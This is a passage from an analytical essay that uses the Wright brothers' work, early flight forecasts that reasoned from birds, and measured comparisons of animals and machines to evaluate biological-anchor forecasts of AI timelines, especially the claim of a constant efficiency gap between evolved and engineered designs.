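A wing meets the air at much the same speed along its whole length, but a propeller blade moves faster towards its tip. The Flyer's propellers were 8.5 feet (2.6 metres) across and turned 340 times a minute, so the tips moved sideways at about 46 metres per second while the machine flew forwards at 13.4. The air therefore met the tip at about 16° to the plane in which the propeller turned. Halfway along the blade, the sideways speed was half as great and the angle was about 30°. A good blade has to be twisted so that each part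 meets the air at an efficient angle. Once they knew these angles, the brothers could look up the lift and drag of each section in their wind-tunnel tables, then work out how much thrust the blade would give and how hard the engine would have to turn it.

The resulting propellers were about 66% efficient, the figure used in the earlier power calculation. Orville thought few marine or air propellers of 1916 exceeded it. No part of a bird spins like a propeller, and earlier inventors had come up with the idea but had no good way to design one. The Wrights' propeller design owed less to nature than any of their other advances, although the curved wing sections in their tables came partly from Lilienthal and so, indirectly, from birds.

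### Whether the success was unrelated to birds

Smithsonian Magazine's *How We Lifted Flight from Bird Evolution* (2020) calls notes and inspiration from bird flight "integral" to the invention of the airplane. Shapell's introduction to Orville's 1919 letter goes further, describing the observation that birds roll by changing the angle of their wingtips as crucial to the brothers' success. Orville does not mention wingtips in the letter. He wrote about how birds soar and reported that attempts to imitate them without a motor had not been very successful.

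The Wrights paid attention to birds, so the claim that their success came from work unrelated to birds is wrong if it means they ignored them. Wilbur wrote about birds in his first letters to the Smithsonian and to Chanute. He later told Chanute that Kitty Hawk was a splendid place to watch soaring, with at least a hundred large birds living within half a mile of the camp. Birds also influenced the curved wing through Lilienthal. But watching birds could not have supplied the lift coefficients, the reversal of the centre of pressure, the linked rudder or the propeller, all of which took experiments or crashes. Wilbur made a similar point in the lecture, where he compared a flying machine to a difficult horse and said that anyone who wanted perfect safety should sit on a fence and watch the birds, while anyone who wanted to learn had to mount.

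The brothers didn't use birds to work out how much power they needed, either. Wilbur calculated from the 1901 machine's glides that it met 40 pounds of resistance at 24 miles per hour with a man on board. Allowing for the motor's weight, he thought that a 100-pound engine producing 6 horsepower, or about 100 watts per kilogram, would probably be enough. The Flyer turned out heavier and needed more power, but the ratio was about right. In January 1905, a year after they had flown, Wilbur wrote to Chanute that the brothers were considering how much power birds expend. They had been reading Cayley's calculation for a crow, which Cayley himself had thought too favourable, and Wilbur couldn't finish a similar one because he lacked definite information. So two of the world's best-informed people on flight had no reliable figure for the bird's side of muscle parity.

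### What a stronger engine could have replaced

A defender of Kokotajlo can accept all this and reply that later inventors would have needed less insight because they would have had better engines. This is a good reply for wings. If an inventor had trusted the old tables and got a third of the expected lift, the machine could still have flown at the same wing angle and L/D with √3, or about 1.7, times the planned speed and power. Langley's engine had more than enough power for that. Much of the wind tunnel's benefit to the Wrights was that it let them fly on 12 horsepower.

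A stronger engine would also have helped with turning. In a banked turn the lift tilts sideways, so the wings have to produce more of it to hold the machine up. By the 1.5-power rule, a 30° bank takes about a quarter more power than level flight, and the 1903 Flyer had only 10 to 15% to spare. When the brothers began flying in circles in Ohio, their machine sometimes lost speed in a turn and sank towards the ground. They eventually learned to lower the nose and pick up speed, which would have been less urgent with a more powerful engine.

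But no one could have worked out how to bank, or how to stop the nose from swinging the wrong way, just by adding power. The brothers didn't think a lack of power had limited their first flights. In a January 1904 letter published by Shapell, they reported having more power than level flight required and said the operator's inexperience had limited the longest flight. Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly* calls the 1903 machine a rough draft, and possibly the worst aeroplane ever to fly. By its count, the brothers needed another 154 flights in 1904 and 1905 to turn it into an aircraft they could launch, control and land at will. They had stronger engines by then but still had to redesign the controls.

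Orville argued in 1916 that nobody else had equalled the flights of December 1903 for nearly five years, and then only with a machine based on published drawings of the Wrights' early designs. He added that every practical aeroplane used their system of control, which he had spent years defending in patent suits. He exaggerated the delay, since Farman flew further and for longer than the 1903 flights in January 1908. His claim about control is stronger, but it shows only that others adopted the Wrights' solution once it was available. The brothers' papers record how two people with a weak engine and little money learned to fly. The Wrights never tried a poor design with plenty of power, so their records can't show how soon a less perceptive inventor with 50 horsepower would have found another way to keep the wings level.

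## Forecasts of flight that reasoned from birds

In the fifteen years before the Wrights flew, several prominent Americans used birds to argue that people would not fly soon, or ever. Engines were getting much lighter at the time, so their articles are a fair test of how well people could predict flight by comparing machines with nature.

### The heaviest bird as an upper limit

Joseph Le Conte, a geologist at the University of California, published "The Problem of a Flying Machine" in 1888. He observed that no flying animal weighs much more than 50 pounds (23 kilograms). He thought an animal's body was a far more effective machine than anything engineers could hope to build, so he concluded that no flying machine could weigh more than 50 pounds either. Since a machine with its fuel and engineer would have to weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds, he thought it physically impossible to build one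 that could lift, support and propel itself.

Le Conte's weights were reasonable. The Flyer weighed 750 pounds, and 50 pounds is about right for living birds, although the largest pterosaurs were probably several times heavier. His mistake was to treat nature as an upper limit on engineering, and to assume that what was true of the engines of his day would be true of all future engines. This was an easy mistake to make in 1888, when engines were still much heavier for their power than bird muscle. In the conclusion of *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894), Chanute put the lightest steam engines in use in 1890 at 60 pounds per horsepower, and bird muscle in ordinary flight at about 20. By the time the book came out, about six years after Le Conte's forecast, Hiram Maxim had an engine that weighed 8 pounds per horsepower.

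Le Conte's limit also depends heavily on the engine. Under the sixth-root rule for machines that keep a bird's shape, an engine about 1.6 times as powerful for its weight as muscle would raise a 50-pound limit to 750 pounds. This calculation leaves out the strength of the frame, which sets a separate limit, but it means that even a modest improvement on muscle would overturn his conclusion.

### Newcomb's cube law

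Simon Newcomb, an astronomer with a worldwide reputation, reasoned from geometry in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). He compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger has eight times the weight but only four times the wing area, and he thought its engine would have less than eight times the power. He inferred that the first machine to fly would be the smallest possible one, made by a watchmaker and carrying nothing heavier than an insect. He thought animals followed the same rule, since most flyers are insects and the largest flyer, the condor, is said to fly with difficulty after a heavy meal.

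Langley's steam models had flown five years earlier. They were too small to carry a person but far larger than anything a watchmaker would build.

Newcomb was right about how weight and area grow, but he left out speed. The larger machine can make up the missing lift by flying only 1.4 times as fast, which takes 1.4 times as much power per kilogram. Chanute's book compares a duck with a swallow. The duck has about an eighth as much wing area per pound, and by Chanute's calculation it makes up for this by flying not quite three times as fast. The Flyer weighed 34,000 times as much as a ten-gram machine that might fit in a watch-case. By the same rule, it would need less than six times as much power per kilogram, even if it had the same shape.

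Newcomb also imagined the wrong kind of wing. He wanted a metal so light and stiff that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as rigid as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Such a sheet would have more than eight times the Flyer's wing area. The Wrights needed no new metal because their wings got their stiffness from wire-braced wooden frames covered with cloth.

Newcomb returned to the subject in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, two weeks after Langley's full-size machine first fell into the Potomac. His *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906) reprints the article together with passages from the earlier one. The article makes a better objection to reasoning from birds: a bird has its own brain and nerves, whereas a flying machine must carry a man to do their work. Newcomb counted the man as 150 pounds of dead weight, and wrote that "the example of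 the bird does not prove that man can fly." His logic is correct, because birds prove only that something of their own size and construction can fly. A forecast about something larger or built differently needs a calculation like the one Newcomb got wrong.

Newcomb also thought landing might be impossible. He imagined a flat wing ten feet square, moving at several hundred feet per second, whose pilot would plummet as soon as he slowed down. But by the lift equation, a hundred square feet of the Flyer's curved wing could have carried its full 750 pounds at about 100 feet per second. The actual Flyer had about five times that area and needed only 44 feet per second. Chanute had already explained how to land a glider in *Experiments in Flying* (1900), which appeared in *McClure's* fifteen months before the magazine published Newcomb's first article. Chanute's party copied the sparrow, which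 throws its body back just before landing and tilts its wings nearly perpendicular to its path. They tried this "with misgivings" and found that it worked perfectly.

Newcomb admitted that his law applied only to machines built on the same model. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could avoid it by, in effect, combining many small machines. Newcomb agreed that enough hummingbirds could carry a party of people, but he asked how anyone would combine their forces. To rule out flight, he therefore needed to show that no change of design would help, and he never did. He still considered the case against long-distance flight as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact could be, barring a discovery such as a way to reverse gravity or a material a hundred times as strong as steel.

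Newcomb did better with airships. A balloon's lift grows with its volume, while its drag grows only with its surface area, so larger balloons should work better. He suggested an airship at least 200 feet across and four or five times as long, which might travel much faster than an ocean liner. The great airships of the 1930s were slimmer than that, but they were about 800 feet long and easily faster than any liner. A scaling law can give good forecasts when the forecaster includes the quantities that matter.

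Newcomb also argued from history. He thought inventors almost never solve a problem that has defeated their predecessors unless somebody first discovers a new agency. George Melville, the chief engineer of the US Navy, made a similar argument in a December 1901 article, dismissing confident predictions of flight after so many failed attempts to imitate birds. Both men assumed that inventors were still making the same attempt with the same means. But by 1901 inventors had engines several times lighter than those of 1890, and Lilienthal and others had made thousands of glides.

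### Evolution's time and engineers' time

The most famous of these forecasts appeared in *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, an editorial the *New York Times* published on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's first failure. The editorial is partly a joke at the expense of Langley's pilot, Manly. Its writer supposed that evolution might take a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into a good flyer, or ten thousand if the bird had no wings. Mathematicians and mechanics might build a machine that flies in one to ten million years.

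The writer therefore expected engineers to take a thousand times as long as evolution. The writer argued that a bird that wants to fly keeps trying until it can, and that its body helps the process along, whereas a machine's materials are passive. The writer also thought that mechanics could never build exactly what mathematicians had calculated, and that flight left almost no room for error.

The editorial's first reason is bad biology, since wanting to fly doesn't give a bird's descendants better wings. Its starting figures are also wrong. Wings took millions of years to evolve, so with realistic figures the same reasoning would have put the aeroplane billions of years away. But the basic mistake was to estimate how long engineers would need from how long evolution took. Evolution depends on useful variations appearing and spreading over many generations, whereas the Wrights could change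 one feature of a wing on purpose and measure the result the same day. They flew 69 days after the editorial appeared. Cotra's evolution anchor is more careful, because it treats evolution's total computation as probably more than developers will need, not as a minimum.

### Optimists and the weight of engines

Other writers used birds to argue that flight was possible. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* discussed a one-horsepower steam engine that weighed 13 pounds, apparently the one that won Stringfellow his prize in 1868. A wild goose often weighs more than that engine with its boiler and propeller, and must use far less power, so the article concluded that engines could be light and powerful enough for flight. Its writer first had to dismiss a seventeenth-century estimate by Giovanni Borelli, who studied animal movement, that a goose exerts 400 horsepower.

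This is an argument from muscle parity, but it gives no date. Anyone who had applied the reasoning of Kokotajlo's Shorty to Stringfellow's engine, and allowed a few years to work out the details, would have expected aeroplanes in the 1870s.

Chanute made the fullest comparison of engines with muscle. He estimated that muscle weighed about 20 pounds per horsepower in ordinary flight, and only 5 or 6 for a short time when a bird was rising. That is about 80 watts per kilogram in ordinary flight and 270 to 330 when rising, close to the modern range of 100 to 400. A decent estimate of birds' power had therefore been in print for eleven years when Wilbur couldn't find definite information on it in 1905. By Chanute's figures, engines overtook the power per pound of muscle in ordinary flight between 1890 and 1894, but they still fell slightly short of muscle during takeoff.

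However, he estimated how light a motor had to be from tests he collected of models and experimental wings, not from muscle. He worked out how much weight each kind of machine could carry per horsepower, then guessed what share of that weight could go to the motor. The table compares his results with the Flyer's actual figures, based on an engine of 12 horsepower and 200 pounds (91 kilograms).

| Machine | Pounds carried per horsepower | Share left for the motor | Motor weight per horsepower (lb) |
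|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting screws, as in a helicopter | 45 | 1/3 | 15 |
| Flapping wings | 100 | 1/4 | 25 |
| Aeroplane | 100 | 1/2 | 50 |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 62 | 27% | 17 |

Flapping wings are at a disadvantage to fixed ones because they must be strong enough to withstand constant reversals of strain, which leaves less weight for the motor. Chanute was too optimistic about aeroplanes by a factor of three. But he knew his estimates were rough, and he suggested that success might be possible with motors of 10 or 15 pounds per horsepower, only a little lighter than the one the Wrights used. He also advised inventors to keep their wing area per pound within the range of fast-flying birds, and the Flyer's was within it.

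Chanute also knew about the cube law, but instead of calling flight impossible, he concluded that inventors should build the smallest machine that could carry one man. The Wrights had met the law in childhood, when they built larger copies of a toy helicopter they called a "bat" and found that the bigger ones flew less well. In *Wright Brothers Aeroplane* they recalled that they hadn't known a machine of twice the size would need eight times the power. (By the scaling rule it is about eleven.) Maxim accepted that large frames are relatively weak but still saw advantages in building big, since large engines were lighter for their power than small ones and the pilot made up less of the total weight.

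Chanute also came closest to predicting a date. In his 1900 article he recalled that he had put away his notes on flight in 1874 because they were distracting him from his work. He took them out again fourteen years later, partly because engines were by then approaching birds' muscles in lightness. He added that somebody might well fly about a mile with a motor "within a year or so". The Wrights first flew that far in 1904, so he was about three years too early. His longer-range predictions were less accurate. He expected future flying machines to carry preferably one man and to reach at most perhaps 80 or 100 miles per hour.

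Even so, he based his date on several inventors preparing to try, not on muscle parity, although he thought they should solve the problem of balance first. Langley was also hopeful after his models flew, and wrote in 1897 that the way through the air would soon be open. But in *The Langley Aerodrome* he wrote that the constant rocking and balancing of gulls and buzzards suggested to him that a machine would need more than mechanical power. None of these writers predicted a date from muscle parity, so Shorty's forecast is a reconstruction of what somebody could have said.

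Reasoning from birds might have produced a fairly good forecast. A reader of Chanute's book in 1894 who allowed five years after engines matched muscle would have expected flight at the end of the decade. That is a few years too early, but far better than Newcomb or the *Times* managed. However, the reader would have had to ignore Stringfellow's engine and use Chanute's figure for ordinary flight.

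### Wilbur's fifty years and the forecasts people remember

In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later, and Wilbur said he had avoided predictions ever since. Yudkowsky appears to have this remark in mind in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he argues that people almost never get the date of an invention right until it is about two years away, and often not even then.

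Wilbur Wright seems to have judged the time remaining from the size of that summer's setback with the glider; his forecast had nothing to do with birds. He recalled the forecast in a self-deprecating way after he became famous, so he may have embellished the story. In September 1901 he told engineers that balance and steering were the only serious difficulties left. If both accounts are accurate, knowing which problem remained gave him little idea of how long it would take to solve.

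People remember forecasts like these because they failed so badly. A few years later, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* brought up Newcomb's proof to contrast it with what aeroplanes could by then do. Chanute's much better forecast is less fun to repeat. Optimists who promised flying machines decades too soon are also easy to overlook, as are the many sceptics who were right. Until 1903, nearly everyone who had predicted that nobody would fly an aeroplane in the next ten years had been correct.

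Quotation can also make a forecaster look more certain than he was. Today in Science History quotes a sentence from Newcomb's 1903 article calling it "quite likely" that people in the twentieth century would use natural forces to fly between continents faster than a bird. The wording in the 1906 reprint is only "not impossible". He meant forces that nobody had yet discovered, so his argument about engines and wings was still wrong, but he was not saying that people would never fly. Even so, according to *They Wouldn't Believe*, many Americans dismissed reports of the Wrights' flights partly because they believed Newcomb had proved such machines impossible.

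These articles therefore can't show how often forecasts from birds fail. That would require collecting every prediction about flight, famous or not, in, say, a dozen magazines from 1880 to 1903, and comparing those that relied on birds with those that relied on engines or experiments. The errors in the reasoning can be identified without such a count. Readers could have found most of them at the time, since Chanute had published the engine weights in 1894 and every designer used a formula that included the effect of speed on lift.

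## Measurement: evolved and engineered machines compared

Le Conte thought that engineers could never match an animal's body. Cotra makes a milder assumption in nature's favor when she allows a machine ten times the brain's processing rate. Researchers have since collected enough data on animals and machines to compare them, and the machines do better on many measures.

### Energy in flight

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with nine machines. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know what to expect of artificial minds relative to biological ones. Its researchers began with the Boeing 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly. They chose these animals because both fly long distances but have very different bodies.

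All three were surprisingly close on one measure, so the researchers looked for machines designed to save energy. They added the human-powered Gossamer Albatross, a paramotor (a paraglider whose pilot wears a large fan) and the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol. They also included several ordinary aeroplanes, though the reasons are now unclear. They wanted to include tiny drones but found no data.

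The study measures distance flown per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule. It also multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, to credit heavy flyers for the weight they carry. Where an input was uncertain, the researchers calculated a best and a worst case, which always differed by less than a factor of ten. Some of the underlying biological research is rough. *Flights of wonder*, the post that announced the results, mentions that people studying monarch butterflies in 1979 weighted dead ones with plasticine and threw them across a room.

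Animals led machines on both measures in 2020. The albatross did 2 to 8 times as well as the 747 on mass times distance per unit of energy, and the butterfly flew 3,000 to 20,000 times as far per unit of energy as the model aeroplane. According to *Flights of wonder*, "evolution mostly won". In October 2022, AI Impacts (2020) added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft that scored about fifty times as high as the albatross on mass times distance per unit of energy. That put machines ahead on that measure and cut the butterfly's lead in distance per unit of energy to a factor of about 200.

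The table gives the middle estimates for the main entries. The years are for first flights, except for the Gossamer Albatross and the model aeroplane, where they are for the record crossings.

| Flyer | Year | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | The same × 9.8 | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | – | 0.21 | 2.1 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | – | 2.2 | 22 | 240 |
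| Wright Flyer | 1903 | 0.042 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Wright Model B | 1910 | 0.078 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Vickers Vimy | 1917 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 0.038 |
| P-51 Mustang | 1940 | 0.38 | 3.7 | 0.083 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 1979 | 0.32 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Airbus A320 | 1987 | 0.47 | 4.6 | 0.0078 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 1988 | 0.61 | 6.0 | 0.0021 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm | 2003 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 32 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 2018 | 111.7 | 1,100 | 1,490 |

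The last column mostly reflects size. The table implies a mass of about 0.6 grams for the butterfly and nearly 300 tonnes for the 747. If both were equally efficient for their weight, the butterfly would fly about 500 million times as far per joule. It flies only about 170 million times as far, so the 747 is about three times as efficient for its weight. Mass times distance per unit of energy is therefore a more useful measure for comparing designs.

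### What wind and sunlight do to the ranking

That measure has a simple physical meaning. To fly a distance d in level flight, a machine has to do work equal to its drag times d, or m·g·d/(L/D). If ε is the fraction of its fuel or food energy that it turns into this work, it uses E = m·g·d/((L/D)·ε). Rearranging gives

g × (m·d/E) = (L/D)·ε

so multiplying the score by 9.8 gives the lift-to-drag ratio times overall efficiency. Here ε includes losses in the engine or muscles as well as in the propeller.

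Most of the machines pass this check. The A320's 4.6 is about what an airliner with an L/D of 17 would get if it put 27% of its fuel's energy into useful work. Given the L/D of 8.3 and propeller efficiency of 66% used earlier, the Flyer's 0.4 implies that its engine turned about 7 or 8% of the petrol's energy into shaft power. That is poor but believable for 1903. The Gossamer Albatross's result implies that its pilot's muscles turned about 15% of his food energy into work, which is reasonable.

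The albatross's score of 22 is too high for a bird flying on its own power. Its lift-to-drag ratio is about 20 and muscles turn roughly a fifth of food energy into work, so in still air it should score about 4, or 0.4 kg·m/J, which is close to the A320. The rest comes from the wind, because albatrosses gain energy by repeatedly climbing into the faster wind above the waves and turning back down. AI Impacts counted only the energy the bird supplied itself. By the same accounting, a glider's score has no upper limit, since its pilot can use rising air to fly hundreds of kilometres without fuel.

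The Zephyr's score of 1,100 can't represent the energy it actually spent, because the best gliders have an L/D of about 70 and ε can't exceed 1. Together, the Zephyr's two scores imply a mass of 75 kilograms and an energy use of 0.67 joules per metre. An aircraft that used so little energy would have a drag of at most 0.67 newtons, about the weight of an egg. If the Zephyr's L/D is 30 and it turns 75% of its electricity into useful work, it needs about 33 joules per metre, fifty times as much.

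On those assumptions, the Zephyr would score 2.3 kg·m/J, almost the same as the albatross. If the calculation instead counted all the sunlight reaching its solar cells, and the cells converted a quarter of it, the score would drop to about 0.6, the same as the 747's. If sunlight were not counted, as wind is not for the albatross, the Zephyr's energy use would be recorded as zero and its score would be infinite.

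A score of 111.7 fits none of these cases. It may come from dividing the distance of a very long flight by the energy in one battery charge. A Zephyr stayed up for nearly 26 days in 2018. At 20 metres per second it would have covered about 45,000 kilometres, and at 0.67 joules per metre it would have used about 8 kilowatt-hours, which is a plausible battery capacity for an aircraft of that weight. This is a guess, but the score shouldn't be used to judge whether engineers or evolution did better.

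Excluding the Zephyr and any help from the wind, the best animals and the best aeroplanes in the table are within a small factor of each other. Kokotajlo's point that aeroplanes succeeded despite wasting energy therefore applies much better to the Flyer than to a modern airliner. In 2020, AI Impacts noticed that all the scores on this measure lay within two orders of magnitude, and took this as some evidence of a natural band that more effort would not easily exceed. The scores are limited in this way because, in the formula, L/D has a limited range among practical flyers, and no flyer can turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into work.

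### The force of motors and muscles

A similar limit appears when researchers compare motors by force. In *Molecules, muscles, and machines*, Marden and Allen (2002) collected the maximum force of motors ranging from single protein molecules to rockets and found two groups. In the group that moves cyclically, the maximum net force is proportional to the motor's mass, averaging 57 newtons per kilogram with a standard deviation of 14. This group includes flying insects and birds, swimming fish, running animals, piston engines, electric motors and jets. Despite their different materials, they can all produce a force of roughly six times their own weight.

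The other group, which includes winches, rockets and single muscle cells, moves a load steadily in a straight line. The maximum force of these motors grows with the two-thirds power of their mass. Their cross-section grows with mass in the same way, as wing area does, so force is proportional to cross-section. *The force has limits* (Hess, Katira and Rodriguez, 2024) puts the maximum force of a one-kilogram motor at about 1,000 newtons and shows that natural and artificial motors fall near the same line over more than 25 orders of magnitude in mass.

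Marden and Allen suggest why better materials haven't put engineers' motors far above the line. The stress a material can take before it deforms permanently rises roughly in proportion to its density, so a motor made of a stronger material also tends to be heavier. Steel is about 100 times as stiff as plastic but only about 10 times as strong. Motors also have to pass their force through narrow parts. The crankshaft of one large Dodge car engine takes up less than 1% of the engine's cross-section, and the filaments that carry tension through a muscle make up less than 3% of the muscle's. Their arguments explain the straight-line motors better than the cyclical ones, for which they knew of no theory.

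In these results, evolved and engineered motors produce about the same force per kilogram across a huge range of devices, which looks like good support for a constant gap, but their power per kilogram varies enormously. A motor that produces 57 newtons per kilogram delivers 114 watts per kilogram if it pushes its load at 2 metres per second, and 1,140 at 20 metres per second. Engines overtook muscle in power-to-weight ratio while staying about level with it in force, so a researcher who compared only force would miss a large and growing gap in power.

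A difference in size can also make one machine look better than another. Under the two-thirds rule, a one-gram straight-line motor produces ten times as much force per kilogram as a one-kilogram motor of the same quality. Someone who compared a one-gram muscle with a one-kilogram winch might therefore think the muscle was ten times better, when the difference came entirely from size.

### Better parts, worse runners

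Legged robots are a harder case for forecasts based on a single quantity. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, compared them with animals on range, agility and robustness, and found animals ahead on all three. Ranger, a robot that walked 65 kilometres in 31 hours on one battery charge, used half as much energy per unit of weight and distance as a walking person. But it walked on a smooth track, and a small rock could have tripped it. Animals keep moving after losing a limb, and run over ground with bumps taller than they are.

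The researchers then looked for the cause in five subsystems, and mostly failed to find it there:

| Subsystem | Where animals lead | Where machines lead |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Fat delivers 50 times as much energy per kilogram as batteries, and over twice as much as engine fuel | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram; petrol tanks refuel at least ten times as fast |
| Frame | More varied fine structure, which in bone stops cracks from spreading | Carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff as bone for its density, and about ten times as strong |
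| Actuation | Muscle has 2 to 5 times the torque per kilogram of a motor without gears | Good gearing closes the torque gap; motors have at least ten times the peak power per kilogram |
| Sensing | Far more touch and strain sensors (people have about 250,000) | Strain gauges can be many orders of magnitude more sensitive |
| Control | Far more neurons and connections | Network cables carry signals with less than a thousandth of the delay |

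Fat and touch sensors explain some of the animals' advantage. To see whether parts could explain most of it, Burden and colleagues imagined a cyborg that combined the best animal and engineered parts, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, and electronic wiring. They suspect that roboticists still couldn't make it run as well as an animal, even in a simulation where nothing broke and computing power was almost unlimited. They conclude that animals outperform robots because of how their parts work together.

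Agility and robustness are difficult to engineer. Engineers have no good measures of either to optimise, improving one part can make another worse, and nobody can predict how a combination of parts will behave from the parts alone. There are also far too many combinations to try them all.

Burden and colleagues reached this conclusion by elimination, and nobody has built the cyborg that would test it. They also had no principled way to decide how much each measure should count. For example, if running needs an animal's whole brain, then the number of neurons counts heavily and the parts do explain much of the gap. They doubt that running needs the whole brain, because some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons.

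Still, the result is awkward for Shorty, Kokotajlo's optimist. Motors had at least ten times the power-to-weight ratio of muscle, yet robots in 2024 still ran worse than animals. A forecaster who treated that ratio as the key variable for running would have expected robots to catch up sooner. The remaining problem resembles the control problem that the Wrights faced, except that a large surplus of power had not made it easy to solve.

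Shorty could reply that engineers solved fast travel over land long ago, with wheels and roads. A car easily outruns a cheetah, much as a fixed-wing aeroplane outflies a bird. Burden and colleagues restricted their study to legs, which excludes the design change that made machines so successful. But wheels work well only on prepared or fairly smooth ground, so the reply is good if the goal is only fast transport but much weaker if the machine must go wherever an animal goes.

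Robots have had far less time to improve than animals. The researchers estimate that there have been between 1,000 and 10 million times as many generations of animals as of robots. They expect robots to outperform animals eventually, because engineers can copy a good idea from one machine to another, whereas an improvement that evolves in cockroaches cannot spread to cheetahs.

### Leaves and solar cells

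Plants and solar cells both collect sunlight, but plants store the energy as fuel while solar cells produce electricity. To compare them more fairly, Robert Blankenship and colleagues assumed in a 2011 article in *Science* that the electricity was used to make hydrogen, which is also a fuel, by splitting water. They estimated that such a system would store about 10% of the sunlight that reached the cells, averaged over a year. Crops usually store no more than about 1%, and algae in specially designed tanks about 3%. The engineered system is therefore 3 to 10 times as efficient.

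Plants do better during a good growing season, when some crops convert around 4% of the sunlight they receive. They also lose much of the sunlight because photosynthesis cannot use most of the infrared, a limit that has little to do with how well a plant is built. Plants are ahead of solar panels in other ways that matter, since they build and repair themselves from air, water and soil and make seeds, while a panel needs a factory.

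The price per watt of solar panels has fallen more than a hundredfold since the 1970s, while the efficiency of ordinary silicon cells has risen only a few-fold. A comparison of leaves with panels on cost would therefore give very different answers in 1975 and 2025, but a comparison on efficiency would change much less.

### How good are birds' wings?

All these comparisons use nature's best designs as the standard, and those designs may be far from the best possible. Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, tested this for the outlines of bird wings. They photographed or collected images of 1,139 fully spread wings from 36 of the 41 living orders of birds. From the variation among these wings, they generated a grid of 506 possible outlines that extended 20% beyond anything in nature. They discarded 75 outlines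 that crossed over themselves and scored the rest before checking where real birds fell on the grid.

The study used four measures. Aspect ratio, the square of a wing's length divided by its area, indicates how efficiently a bird can travel. The other three indicate how tightly it can turn, how readily it can start a sudden manoeuvre, and how its wingtip balances lift against drag.

Albatrosses and other soaring seabirds had the most slender wings, yet these were on average only 65% similar to the best outline for aspect ratio, and only about 60% similar to the best outline on a combination of measures suited to how they fly. Hummingbirds came within about 3 to 6% of the best outline for agile flight. Penguins, which use their wings to swim, were 83% similar to it. Many songbirds were far from the best outline on every measure. Benton Walters, who led the study, told the University of Bristol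 that for many birds "good enough is good enough when it comes to flight".

The percentages are less exact than they look. The best outline for aspect ratio is the most slender one on the grid, so albatrosses would have scored worse on a wider grid. The flat outlines also leave out body size, wing thickness and how the wing flexes during a wingbeat. Walters and colleagues acknowledge that the outlines underrate condors and other birds that spread their wingtip feathers to reduce drag.

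The albatross probably falls short for two reasons. An even longer, thinner wing would make it harder to take off and land without wind, and an albatross has to land to nest. It also has to turn constantly to gain energy from the wind. Designers can give a glider longer, thinner wings because it has a runway and somebody to tow it. Other groups fall short as well. *Morphological constraints in hymenopteran forewings limit flight efficiency optimization* (Fadel, Milla Carmona and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to 298 forewings of wasps, bees, ants and sawflies, and found them clustered among designs of moderate performance.

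Engineers who build a wing more efficient than a bird's may have improved on a trait that evolution only partly selected for. Matching a hummingbird's agility would be a harder test.

### The constant-gap claim

No machine did the same work as a brain, so Cotra needed a general relation between natural and engineered devices. She took it partly from Christiano's eight-page comparison of the two, which found human designs 10 to 1,000 times worse than natural ones on energy use. If the gap is about the same in every field, a forecaster can measure it where both kinds of device exist and apply it to the brain.

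Cotra also compared AI programs with animals. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay about her report, gives the example of AlphaStar, a StarCraft program that used about as much computation while playing as a honeybee's brain and seemed about as impressive. The essay questions what both could be impressive at ("Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?"). Without a task that both perform, the comparison is mostly a matter of taste.

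Cotra used these two sources to settle on her tenfold penalty, which is at the bottom of Christiano's range for energy. The penalty is also small compared with the uncertainty about the brain's computing rate. Joe Carlsmith, another analyst at Open Philanthropy, had put that rate anywhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The central figure of 10¹⁵ comes from about 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), each passing on about one signal a second, with one operation per signal.

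The penalty has a larger effect on training than on running the model. In Cotra's formula, training compute grows with F, the processing rate, and with the number of parameters to the power 0.8. She makes the number of parameters proportional to F, so training compute grows as F to the power 1.8. A tenfold penalty therefore raises it by

10^1.8 ≈ 63

At the rates she assumes for prices, algorithms and spending after 2025, affordable compute grows 63-fold in just under five years. If the right penalty were 1,000, the top of Christiano's range, training compute would rise by a factor of about 250,000, and affordable compute would take about 14 years to grow that much. If engineers matched nature, there would be no penalty, and the neural network anchors would give dates nearly five years earlier.

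Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarised Cotra's report for his newsletter, discussed the claim in December 2025. He still preferred biological anchors to other ways of predicting when AI would arrive, but he called the reasoning kind of crazy in absolute terms. The constant-gap claim worried him most. It is hard to believe if each gap comes from how particular devices work, and he thought its support, Christiano's document, was very small and fragile.

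Shah first objected to the choice of measures. The claim can't hold for every possible measure, so its defenders have to say which ones it covers. Christiano's document has an explanation, but Shah didn't think he could use it to repeat the work without relying on the authors' judgement. He also wanted a reason for comparing the sizes of brains and neural networks rather than the computation used to train them.

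He wanted more examples, more careful estimates, and a check on whether the claim also held for the machines of 1950 or 2000. If the gap is the same in every field at each date, engineers must be making progress at about the same rate in all of them.

The claim would also be more believable if it followed from a theory, and Shah sketched one. Evolution and human engineers both search through possible designs. If the set of designs is large and complicated enough, and both are still far from the best one, performance might depend mainly on how much of the set each has effectively searched, which he calls optimisation power. The gap between them on any measure both were trying to improve would then reflect the difference in optimisation power and hardly depend on the field. A forecaster would still have to check that the comparison between brains and AI met the theory's conditions.

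### Testing the claim

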